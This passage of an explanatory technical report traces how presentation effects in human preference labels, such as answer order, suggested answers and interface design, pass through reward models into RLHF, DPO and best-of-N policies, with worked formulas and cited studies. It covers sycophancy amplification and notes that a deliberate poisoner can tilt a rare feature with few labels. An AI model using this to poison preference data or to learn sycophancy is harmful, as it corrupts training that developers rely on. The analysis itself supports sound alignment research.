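# How presentation effects in preference labels pass through reward models into trained policies

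## How a comparison label becomes model behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called the reward model, that gives any answer a single score. They then adjust the language model, called the policy, so that its answers earn higher scores.

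Lambert (2026) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method mainly affects style and preferences that are hard to quantify. Lambert also warns that the reward is at best a proxy for what developers want. If a model is trained hard enough on a proxy, its score can keep rising after its answers have stopped improving, which is called over-optimisation.

Annotators compare two answers on a particular screen, in a particular order, after reading particular instructions. A presentation effect occurs when any of these changes which answer they pick, even though the text of both answers stays the same.

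### From two answers to one score

Comparison screens vary considerably. On Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models, a visitor writes a prompt and sees two answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor then votes with one of four buttons (A, B, tie, both bad) and learns the models' names only afterwards, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026).

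Paid annotation tends to be more elaborate. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an open dataset that NVIDIA built with annotators from the contractor Scale AI. The annotators first rated each answer on five-point scales, then chose among six verdicts running from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. Usually three to five people judged each pair. The team averaged the three verdicts that lay closest together, then discarded the tenth of tasks where even those three were far apart and the 22% whose average rounded to zero (no preference). That left 7,118 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

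The standard way to turn such pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives the probability that annotators choose answer A over answer B as a function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 0.85 gives 70%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only differences matter, since adding ten to every reward changes nothing. To fit the model, developers minimise this loss over all the pairs:

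$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

The loss is 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores it 2 points below, so training adjusts the reward model most on the labels that its current scores get wrong. If annotators choose A in 70% of many pairs of the same kind, the loss is lowest when the rewards differ by the natural logarithm of 70/30, which is 0.85. The fitted difference in reward is therefore the log-odds of the labels, regardless of where the labels came from.

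In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert says the single number reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the annotator's psychology, the interface, and whatever the framing of the comparison nudged people towards.

The strength of a preference can affect training too. Wang and colleagues also tried a version of the loss that counts a "much better" label three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one, and it raised their reward model's score on a standard benchmark from 91.5 to 92.7. Under that loss, a labelling screen that encouraged annotators to state stronger preferences would change the training signal even if they picked the same winners.

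### From a score to a policy

The policy's training has two aims that pull against each other: earn reward, and stay close to the starting model. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big(r(x,y)\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(y|x)\big)$$

where x is a prompt, y an answer that the policy π writes, and π_ref the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and the KL coefficient β sets the price of moving. A smaller β means stronger optimisation.

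This problem has an exact solution. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, prove it for a version with two such penalties, and with one penalty it reduces to

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y|x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Putting the Bradley-Terry result into it connects labels directly to behaviour. If a share p of annotators choose A over B, and the reward model fits them perfectly, then

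$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{ref}(A)}{\pi_{ref}(B)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, and 70% of annotators choose A. At β = 1, the optimal policy's odds of writing A rather than B are 70 to 30, matching the annotators' choices. At β = 0.1, they are about 4,800 to 1. Real training stops well short of this optimum, and developers often rescale rewards, so these odds show the direction of the effect but don't predict its size. Because the optimal policy raises the annotators' odds to the power 1/β, the size of a behavioural change can't be inferred directly from the size of a change in labels.

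Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that approaches the optimum step by step. The policy writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and another network estimates what score to expect for each prompt. Answers that beat the estimate become more probable, and the rest become less probable. "Proximal" refers to a limit on each step. The algorithm gives no credit for moving a probability beyond a set ratio (20% in the runs of He and colleagues), which keeps one unusually high-scoring answer from changing the policy too much. Because the policy writes its own answers during training, it can start producing kinds of text that no annotator compared, for which the reward model has to extrapolate.

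Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Rearranging the exact solution gives the reward of an answer as β times the logarithm of π/π_ref, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so developers can put the expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy directly on the labels. In effect, each label raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. A fault in the labels therefore passes through one stage fewer on its way to the policy, but developers have no separate reward model in which they might detect it.

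In best-of-N, the developer draws N answers from the starting model, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring one, without training the policy. This takes little compute, and researchers often use it as a stand-in for a full training run. Some also fine-tune the model on the winning answers, as He and colleagues did with N = 4. Drawing more answers optimises more strongly for the reward model's score. Suppose half of a model's answers contain bold text, and the reward model prefers bold. If the answers are otherwise equal, the best of four will be bold 15 times in 16, however slight the preference.

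### Tilt, error and disagreement

A label tilt is a systematic shift of comparison labels in one direction. It can come from presentation effects or from poisoning, which is the deliberate altering or adding of labels. A tilt towards a feature such as length or agreement with the user can change labels only in mixed pairs, where one answer has the feature and the other lacks it. The contamination rate, which is the share of labels that have been shifted, therefore needs a stated denominator. If 20 pairs in 100 are mixed and a tilt changes the label in 3 of those 20, the rate is 3% of all pairs and 15% of mixed pairs.

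Random error usually weakens a preference without reversing it. Suppose 70% of careful annotators would choose A, and one label in ten flips by accident. The observed share falls to 66%, and the fitted difference in reward falls from 0.85 to 0.66. If careful annotators are evenly split, random flips leave the split even, but a tilt can shift it to 53 to 47, creating a preference where there was none. Collecting more labels does not remove the tilt. With 10,000 labels, the sampling error on an even split is about half a percentage point, so a three-point tilt is clearly distinguishable from noise and the reward model can fit it.

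Preference labels contain a lot of random error. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs on the same screen again after three days. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". Some of the changes were moves to "about the same" rather than reversals, but labels on close calls are clearly less stable, and these are the labels that a change of presentation could most easily alter.

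The Bradley-Terry fit does not separate real disagreement from random error and presentation effects. A 70–30 split yields the same reward difference whether the 30% made a mistake, followed a cue on the screen, or sincerely preferred the other answer. Telling these apart requires a different kind of data, in which the same person judges the same pair more than once. Repeating the pair on the same screen reveals random error, and changing only the screen reveals a presentation effect. Differences between people that remain after both checks are disagreement.

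Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels are too unstable to count as genuine preferences. They place responses on a spectrum from non-attitudes, where the person answers without having an opinion, through preferences built on the spot from contextual cues, to genuine preferences. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistencies leaned in particular directions and did not average out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Part of that change may come from losing those annotators' sincere views along with their inconsistent answers.

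High agreement between annotators does not rule out a shared bias. Filtering by Wang and colleagues raised their weighted kappa, an agreement statistic on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.489 to 0.878. This is a real gain against random error, but a cue that pushes every annotator the same way would also raise agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that working conditions could have this effect. If long exposure to distressing material led many annotators to favour emotionally validating answers, their labels would carry a correlated signal rather than independent noise. The paper offers this as a hypothesis to audit but has not yet measured it.

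### How far presentation moves labels

The most direct test of screen design is small and provides little evidence about which way design shifts labels. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) had six trained annotators at Google judge machine-written summaries of 500 documents on the screen they were used to, and of 500 on a new one that let them highlight matching words. Average kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46, then recovered to 0.52 over the last hundred annotations as people got used to the tool. The task also changed, from picking the best of five summaries to ranking as many as the annotator wished. The drop therefore combines the effects of interface, task and unfamiliarity, and it could be entirely random error.

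Suggested answers have a much larger effect, and they pull labels toward the suggestion. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 crowdworkers to tag excerpts from community conversations with themes. Without help, the majority verdict of five annotators matched 40% of GPT-4's proposed tags. When other annotators saw those tags as suggestions, the match rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. One theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, went from 4 occurrences to 19. The annotators were tagging text rather than comparing answers, but the mechanism carries over easily to any screen that shows an annotator a model's verdict first.

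In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers accompanied by an invented claim about which system most people preferred. They went along with the claim in 47% of cases, compared with 25% expected from random choice, assuming people were scored the same way as models.

Annotators' choices also depend on what they believe the choices are for. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts, or refuses and leaves both with nothing. About half of the 213 participants saw a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI". They refused unfair offers more often than the other participants did, but treated fair offers no differently. The same happened in a second experiment,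 where participants would never meet the AI they were training. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports that participants who had trained the AI still refused unfair offers more often in a later session, after the training had ended.

Paid annotators usually know that they are training a model, so their labels may not match what they would choose as ordinary users. They may be judging what the model should learn rather than what they want for themselves, and that may even be a better basis for RLHF.

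Answer order is the easiest presentation effect to isolate, because swapping two answers doesn't change their content. The effect is well documented in AI models that act as annotators. He et al. gave such models pairs of answers that people had already judged. On average, the models agreed with the human choice 63.0% of the time when it came first and 69.3% when it came second. If both orders are equally common, the models pick the second answer about 53% of the time.

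Results varied widely around the average. One Llama model's agreement on summaries rose from 27.5% to 93.8% with the swap, while a Mistral model's agreement on harmlessness fell from 73.8% to 53.3%. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, the judges favoured the first slot, choosing it in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in 4.2%. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found across 15 judges that the favoured slot could change from task to task even for the same judge, and that order affected verdicts most when the two answers were close in quality.

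No comparably clear figure has turned up for how order affects people comparing chatbot answers. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) had the right design, with 377 crowdworkers and every pair shown in both orders, but its introduction calls the crowd almost unbiased, while its analysis reports a notable preference for the first answer. Its expert annotators leaned towards the second. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of Indian-language models, human verdicts stayed the same over 90% of the time when a pair was repeated with the answers swapped. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases* puts the human order effect at 0.20, below the 0.24 to 0.25 that random choice would give.

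In Wang and colleagues' data, the second answer won 41.6% of tasks and the first won 36.5%, but stronger models may have supplied more of the second answers. The gap is only slight in the larger successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), and could have the same explanation. The order of the answers probably does affect human judgements in some settings, but the effect is probably small.

Excluding ties, the labels in Wang and colleagues' data also favour one slot about 53 times in 100. The reward model never receives the slot as an input, but labels could also favour something in the answers themselves, such as bold text. If they favoured bold by the same margin in pairs where only one answer used it and the two were otherwise evenly matched, the 53 to 47 split would correspond to a reward difference of 0.12. At β = 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy would turn that difference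 into odds of 3.3 to 1 in favour of bold. Real reward models do not fit their labels perfectly, and real policies do not reach the optimum, so this calculation does not settle how much the reward, and then behaviour, would change if presentation moved a few labels in a hundred.

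## Which label tilts cancel out and which reach the policy

The reward model receives the answers but not the annotator's screen or instructions, so it can learn a label tilt only when the tilt correlates with something in the answers.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects labels but isn't an input to the reward model. Their examples include the annotator's identity, the day of the week, and whether the annotator had to judge helpfulness or harmlessness. Training averages over all of it, and Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar work out the resulting average in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). The Bradley-Terry loss compares the reward model's predictions with the share of comparisons that each answer in a pair won, counting both orders together.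 The best fit reproduces all of these shares if any set of scores can; otherwise, training settles on the scores whose predictions come closest.

### Order effects cancel when the order is random

Suppose annotators with no order effect would choose answer A over answer B with log-odds of 1, which is 73.1% of the time. Now add an order effect of 0.5 in favour of whichever answer comes first. A wins 81.8% of comparisons when it comes first and 62.2% when it comes second. If the order is random, the labels show the average:

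$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(1+0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(1-0.5) = 0.720$$

The fitted difference in reward is the log-odds of 0.720, which is 0.94, so the order effect has made it 6% smaller than the true difference. An order effect of 2 instead of 0.5 would shrink it to 0.45, but no order effect can reverse it. Two equally good answers stay even, because each gains in one order what it loses in the other. Even 0.5 is probably too high for people, since it would mean that the first of two equally good answers wins 62% of the time.

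If A comes from a model whose answers always appear first, every comparison includes the bonus, and the fitted difference is 1.5 instead. The reward model has no input for the slot, but it can detect features typical of that model's answers, such as their length or how they open, and it will score answers with those features higher. With a partial imbalance, the reward model learns part of the effect. If one model's answers come first in 60% of comparisons, they beat equally good rivals 52.4% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 0.10. If stronger models did supply more of the second answers in the HelpSteer2 data, the reward model could have attributed any order effect in those labels to the stronger models' style.

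Developers can also add a position term to the choice model, which in this example would recover the full difference of 1. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, added one when language models compared texts such as cover letters. They report that the exact form of the term hardly affected the fitted scores once the order was random.

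Shuffling the order of answers helps because order is not a property of an answer. It does not remove presentation effects that depend on an answer's content. If the screen renders Markdown, bold text stands out in either position. If annotators are told to reward thoroughness, they favour the longer answer in either position. These effects can tilt the labels even when the screen is identical in every comparison, and the tilt then passes into the reward.

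### Random flips shrink preferences, one-sided labels move them

Accidental errors behave much like a random order. If each label flips with probability s, a preference P becomes

$$P' = (1-s)P + s(1-P) = (1-2s)P + s$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives P′ − ½ = (1 − 2s)(P − ½), so flips shrink every preference's distance from an even split by the same factor. Reward differences shrink most for strong preferences. At s = 0.1, a 99% preference falls to 89.2%, which cuts the reward difference from 4.6 to 2.1, and no difference can exceed 2.2. While s is below one half, no preference changes direction. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it the preferences reverse.

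The ranking of many answers also stays the same, although flipped preferences no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when hidden context is averaged out, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability of beating a randomly drawn alternative. Flips change every Borda count by the same linear formula, so the order does not change. The theorem assumes unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs and a reward function that can take any values. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), policy training then shifts probability towards answers with higher Borda counts.

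Flip rates may differ between slots, for instance if annotators misclick more often when the first answer is better. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that training then faces the same problem as under a single flip rate that lies between the two, so this asymmetry also averages out. A developer who knows the flip rate s can undo the shrinkage. Robust DPO, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels and divides by 1 − 2s, which fails only when s reaches one half. Experiments in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) are consistent with this analysis, since random flips lowered reward models' confidence before they hurt accuracy.

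A presentation effect that favours a feature follows a different formula. Suppose the presentation decides a share t of the labels in mixed pairs, always in favour of the answer with the feature. Then

$$P' = (1-t)P + t$$

where P is the probability that the answer with the feature wins. This pulls preferences towards 100% instead of 50%. An even split becomes 50% plus half of t. A preference of 51 to 49 against the feature reverses once t passes 2%, and one of 55 to 45 reverses at about 9%. Random flips at those rates would leave both pointing the right way.

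### Majority voting can strengthen a shared tilt

Developers often collect several votes on a pair and keep the majority verdict. This works well against random error. If each annotator picks the better answer 70% of the time, a majority of five picks it 84% of the time. But majority voting also amplifies a tilt that annotators share. Suppose two answers are equally good, but each annotator independently picks the one with bold text 52.5% of the time. A majority of five picks it 54.7% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it 69% of the time. With five votes, the fitted difference in reward is 0.19 if the reward model is trained on the majority verdict and 0.10 if it is trained on the individual votes.

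The annotators in this example don't influence one another, but the tilt remains because their average leans one way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* distinguishes this kind of shift from correlation between annotators when it argues that distress could lead them to favour emotionally validating answers. If a share f of labels comes from distressed annotators, and distress raises the probability of choosing such an answer by δ, the average moves by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, it moves by 3 points, whether or not annotators' errors are correlated. Correlation makes the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and the correlation within a group is 0.1, their answers are about as informative as those of 48 independent annotators.

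These values are all illustrative, and the effect is still a hypothesis. The arithmetic shows only that such a tilt would survive aggregation if it existed.

A tilt that all annotators share also can't be identified from the votes alone. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) gives each annotator a personal bias towards a chosen feature. If enough annotators have judged the same pairs in which only one answer has the feature, the votes determine the differences between annotators' biases, but not the average bias. Adding 1 to the reward of every answer with the feature, and subtracting 1 from every annotator's bias, leaves the probability of every vote unchanged. The labels therefore can't distinguish a feature that makes answers better from one that every annotator is equally biased towards. Telling the two apart requires outside evidence, such as votes from annotators known to be unbiased,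 or votes on the same pairs with a different presentation.

### From reward to behaviour

The optimal policy π* multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by a weight, e^(r/β), and divides by Z, the average weight of the starting model's answers. To see why this is the optimum, solve that formula for the reward and substitute the result into the policy's objective, which becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref}) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

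The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second is a penalty that vanishes only when π equals π*.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this reweighting to calculate how much more common a feature becomes. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief, but the mathematics applies to any feature. Let g be 1 for answers that have it and 0 for the rest. Then

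$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{ref}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}$$

Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the KL coefficient, so their weight e^(βr) is e^(r/β) here, and their "small β" means a large KL coefficient. The proof starts from the average of g under the optimal policy, which equals the starting model's average of the product of g and the weight, divided by its average weight. Subtracting the starting average of g leaves the covariance of g and the weight, divided by the average weight. The feature therefore becomes more common exactly when the starting model's answers that have it carry more weight on average than those that lack it. The formula holds at any β and for any bounded measure of behaviour, provided that training reaches the optimum.

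If a share q of the starting model's answers has the feature, the change works out as

$$\frac{q(1-q)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where m₁ is the average weight of answers with the feature and m₀ that of answers without it. The odds of the feature are multiplied by m₁/m₀. The factor q(1 − q) means that reweighting cannot introduce a feature that the starting model never produces, and has little to work on if the feature is very rare or nearly universal.

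When β is large, optimisation is weak and the weight is close to 1 + r/β. The change is then roughly q(1 − q)/β times the gap in mean reward, so the rewards matter only through that gap. As β shrinks, the highest-scoring answers dominate both averages, and the gap in mean reward predicts the change less well.

Best-of-N has its own version of the identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{ref}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{ref}}\big(g,\; U^{N-1}\big)$$

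Here U is an answer's reward quantile, the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. An answer at quantile U outscores N − 1 other independently sampled answers with probability U^(N−1), which explains the exponent. Best-of-N involves no training, so the formula needs no assumptions about it. The formula only requires that answers do not tie for the highest reward.

Best-of-N depends only on how answers rank by reward, so the effect of a reward gap depends on how much rewards vary for other reasons. Suppose 20% of answers contain bold text and bold answers score 0.1 higher. If nothing else affected the reward, the best of 16 would be bold 97% of the time. If rewards within each group also vary normally with a standard deviation of 1, this falls to about 23%. In the second case, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would use bold in 40% of answers, so best-of-16 would understate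 how much that training run could increase the use of bold.

### Which comparisons create the reward gap

Only mixed pairs compare the feature with its absence. Shapira and colleagues therefore summarise a tilt by the average log-odds with which the answer that has the feature wins a mixed pair:

$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

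where y₁ is a random answer with the feature and y₀ a random answer without it. They call this the mixed-pair bias statistic. It equals the reward gap exactly if the annotators' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the labels are unlimited, and the reward function can take any values.

The statistic averages log-odds rather than counting wins. Suppose 80% of bold answers each have a 70% chance of beating a plain one. In the other 20%, the bold markers have broken the layout, and the chance is only 1%. Bold wins 56% of mixed pairs, yet the average log-odds are −0.24, because the log-odds for the broken answers are so strongly negative. A developer who counted only wins would expect a positive reward gap, but the gap would be negative.

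A feature can also become more common after training even when its average reward gap is negative. If the plain answers are all equally good, training at β = 10 makes bold slightly rarer, as the negative gap suggests. But at β = 1 bold becomes more common, and at β = 0.1 its odds rise about 3,800-fold, because the policy can drop the answers with broken formatting and keep the well-formatted ones. Shapira and colleagues give the opposite case, in which a few very high-scoring answers without the feature come to dominate as optimisation strengthens. A reward gap averaged over all answers can therefore wrongly predict whether a feature will become more or less common, particularly when the feature is sometimes done badly.

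The equality between the statistic and the reward gap also fails when preferences do not fit the model. Shapira and colleagues construct four answers with circular preferences (b beats d, d beats c, and c beats b) for which the statistic is 0.32 and the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They also prove that if the win probabilities on mixed pairs stay between 10% and 90%, and the fitted probabilities differ from the true ones by one percentage point on average, the reward gap can fall short of the statistic by at most 0.11.

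That is reassuring for a large tilt, but a presentation effect may well produce a statistic of 0.10 or less, where the bound does not guarantee even the sign. Their experiments on agreement with users are more encouraging, because the sign of the measured reward gap predicted which way best-of-N moved behaviour.

### A 5% tilt, followed to the end

Suppose a presentation effect decides 5% of the labels in mixed pairs in favour of answers with some feature, and the other 95% split evenly. The feature then wins 5% + 47.5% = 52.5% of mixed pairs. The log-odds of a win are 0.10, and under the ideal conditions above, the reward gap is also 0.10. If the reward is otherwise unrelated to the feature, answers with and without it have the same reward distribution apart from this gap, and training multiplies the odds of the feature by exactly e^(0.10/β).

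| KL coefficient β | Odds multiplied by | Feature starts at 1% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 22% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 40% | 73% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 7% | 65% | 88% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A feature that appears in 20% of the starting model's answers doubles in frequency at β = 0.1 and becomes almost universal at β = 0.01. These values are the ends of the usual range for both RLHF and DPO, according to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. If the same 5% of labels had been flipped at random, the split would have stayed even and every row would show the starting share.

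The calculation makes several assumptions that real training violates, and the first is unlimited data. A tilt of 2.5 percentage points reaches twice the sampling error only with about 1,600 mixed pairs. With fewer, the reward model may fit chance differences as large as the tilt or larger. The reward model also has to distinguish the feature from the many other ways the examples differ.

The second is that the reward is otherwise unrelated to the feature. If bold text tended to appear in answers that were slightly worse for other reasons, and this lowered their reward by 0.10, the tilt would exactly offset the reduction and behaviour would not change. If bold answers were slightly better, the policy would use more bold text even without the tilt, and the tilt would add to that increase.

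The third assumption is that training reaches the exact optimum. In practice, developers stop training early, and a network with shared weights cannot adjust the probability of every answer separately. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that reward model errors may interact with over-optimisation in ways that change the prediction.

Ferrara and colleagues measured how far trained models fall from the exact optimum. They took answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and signed each with a first name that signalled a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators then voted with an average bias of about 1 in log-odds towards women's names, and a similar bias towards names common among Black Americans. Before training, the models signed with each group's names about half the time. After DPO, the probability of a favoured name was between 0.96 and 0.99 in models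 with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, a rise of between 3.3 and 4.6 in log-odds. At the exact optimum, a tilt of 1 with β = 0.1 would raise the log-odds by 10. Training produced less than half that rise, but this was enough to make the models' behaviour nearly uniform.

The result with real annotators was less uniform. Ferrara and colleagues used 30,847 judgements by 227 annotators from MultiPref, a public dataset that records who gave each label. The log-odds of winning were 0.99 for much longer answers and 0.98 for answers with Markdown, so the formula would predict similar increases in both features. DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers by a third, from 289 to 385 tokens, but the model's use of Markdown went from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between training runs. In the larger model, Markdown use went from 56.0% to 56.7%.

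The models had nonetheless learned the preference for Markdown. The reward implied by each trained policy was nearly 7 percentage points better at predicting held-out labels on pairs that differed in Markdown than on pairs that did not. So a feature can raise an answer's learned reward and still hardly change how often the policy uses it. The annotators may also have partly preferred better content that happened to be long or formatted, since these labels don't separate quality from length or formatting. The planted signatures are closer to the ideal case than most features of real answers, because they have no bearing on quality and take only a few tokens to change.

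### A share of all pairs or a share of mixed pairs

The 5% in this example is a share of mixed pairs. The share of all pairs is lower and depends on how common the feature is. If a share q of answers has the feature and pairs form at random, mixed pairs make up 2q(1 − q) of the data. When 20% of answers have the feature, 32% of pairs are mixed and the tilt affects 1.6% of all labels. When 0.5% of answers have it, 1% of pairs are mixed and the tilt affects 0.05% of all labels, a hundredth of the 5% rate. The reward gap in the ideal calculation is 0.10 in both cases.

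Length is at the opposite extreme, since two answers rarely have the same length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an analysis in which the rule "prefer the longer answer" applied to over 96% of pairs in two datasets of human preferences and matched about 57% of the labels. For length, then, a share of all pairs nearly equals a share of mixed pairs.

The same number of biased labels has a larger effect when a feature is rare, because fewer pairs are mixed, meaning that only one of the two answers has the feature. Suppose that in 10,000 pairs of equally good answers, 100 labels, or 1%, are decided in the feature's favour. If half of all answers have the feature, about 5,000 pairs are mixed, and the answer with the feature wins 51% of them, which produces a reward gap of 0.04. If only 1% of answers have it, about 200 pairs are mixed, and the answer with the feature wins 75% of them,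 which produces a reward gap of 1.1.

Someone who targets a rare feature can therefore tilt it with few labels, but an incidental effect on that feature is hard for a reward model to learn reliably. If 1% of pairs are mixed, getting the 1,600 mixed pairs needed to distinguish a 5% tilt from sampling error would require 160,000 comparisons.

### Preference collapse

A policy can behave almost uniformly even when the labels have no tilt. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, introduced the name "preference collapse" for training that virtually disregards minority preferences. In their starting example, 51% of people prefer the first of two answers to a prompt. A reward model that represents this perfectly scores the first answer slightly higher, so a policy that maximises reward with no KL penalty will always give that answer.

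The KL penalty reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. If one of two answers is preferred 51% of the time and the starting model is evenly split between them, the optimal policy gives the preferred answer 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.01. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms. People have no strong preference between them and use both in their writing, but the optimal policy would use one nearly all the time.

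A better reward model does not help, because the exponent 1/β applies to whatever preference the reward represents. Xiao and colleagues show that the policy reproduces people's preferences only if β = 1 and the starting model gives every answer the same probability. A starting model that favors some answers adds its own bias. For example, if it writes A four times as often as B and 70% of people prefer B, the optimal policy at β = 1 still writes A 63% of the time.

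The starting model's odds between particular texts are usually far more lopsided than that. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, one answer often had nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect differences in length are the cause, because each additional token lowers a text's probability. This affects a feature such as bold text less, because its share of the probability is summed over many different answers.

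*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that models' output can be less or more varied than the target text, depending on the model and dataset, and that supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, can correct both. The evidence on preference training points more toward reduced variety. The paper cites a study in which RLHF with PPO made summaries more alike, both for a single prompt and across prompts.

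Some sharpening is useful. Annotators in one widely used dataset disagree with each other 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random error. If so, overweighting the majority removes noise, as a majority vote would. For example, suppose 60% of labels favour the better answer, the other 40% are mistakes, and the starting policy gives both answers equal probability. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy then gives the better answer 98% of the time. But the same sharpening applies to a 60% majority caused by how the answers were displayed on screen.

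## Changing what annotators see and are asked

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) traces the effects of several interface changes through to the final policy, though in a simple delivery game rather than a language model. The researchers taught people the game's scoring rules and asked them to compare short routes under different interfaces. They then fitted a reward to each set of labels and computed the best policy for each reward. They wanted labels that better fit the learning algorithm's assumptions, but because everyone learned the same rules, the experiments also show how much an interface can change a learned reward while people's goals stay fixed.

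### Points so far or prospects

In the game, a van moves across a grid one square at a time. Each move onto ordinary road subtracts 1 point, and each move onto brick subtracts 2. A coin adds 1 point and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination adds 50 points, hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the game. People practised on maps that introduced one or two rules at a time, then compared pairs of routes, most of them three moves long.

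There are two sensible ways to judge such a route. Partial return is the sum of the rewards along it. Regret is the amount by which the route lowers the best score the van can still reach. When every move has a certain outcome,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where V* is the highest score obtainable from a square onwards.

Suppose a van is six moves along an ordinary road from a destination worth 50 points, and every move costs 1 point. The direct route takes three moves towards the destination and loses 3 points. A detour takes three moves in the opposite direction and picks up a 1-point coin on the last square, so it loses only 2 points and has the higher partial return. But after the direct route the van can still earn 50 − 3 = 47 points, for a total of 44, the best possible score. After the detour it is nine moves from the destination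 and can finish with at most −2 + 50 − 9 = 39 points. The direct route therefore has a regret of 0 and the detour a regret of 5.

Either statistic can replace an answer's score in the Bradley-Terry formula. In this example, an annotator who judges by partial return would choose the detour 73% of the time, and one who judges by regret would choose the direct route 99% of the time. Both annotators may want the van to score as many points as possible. They differ only in whether they think the question is about the points so far or the van's prospects.

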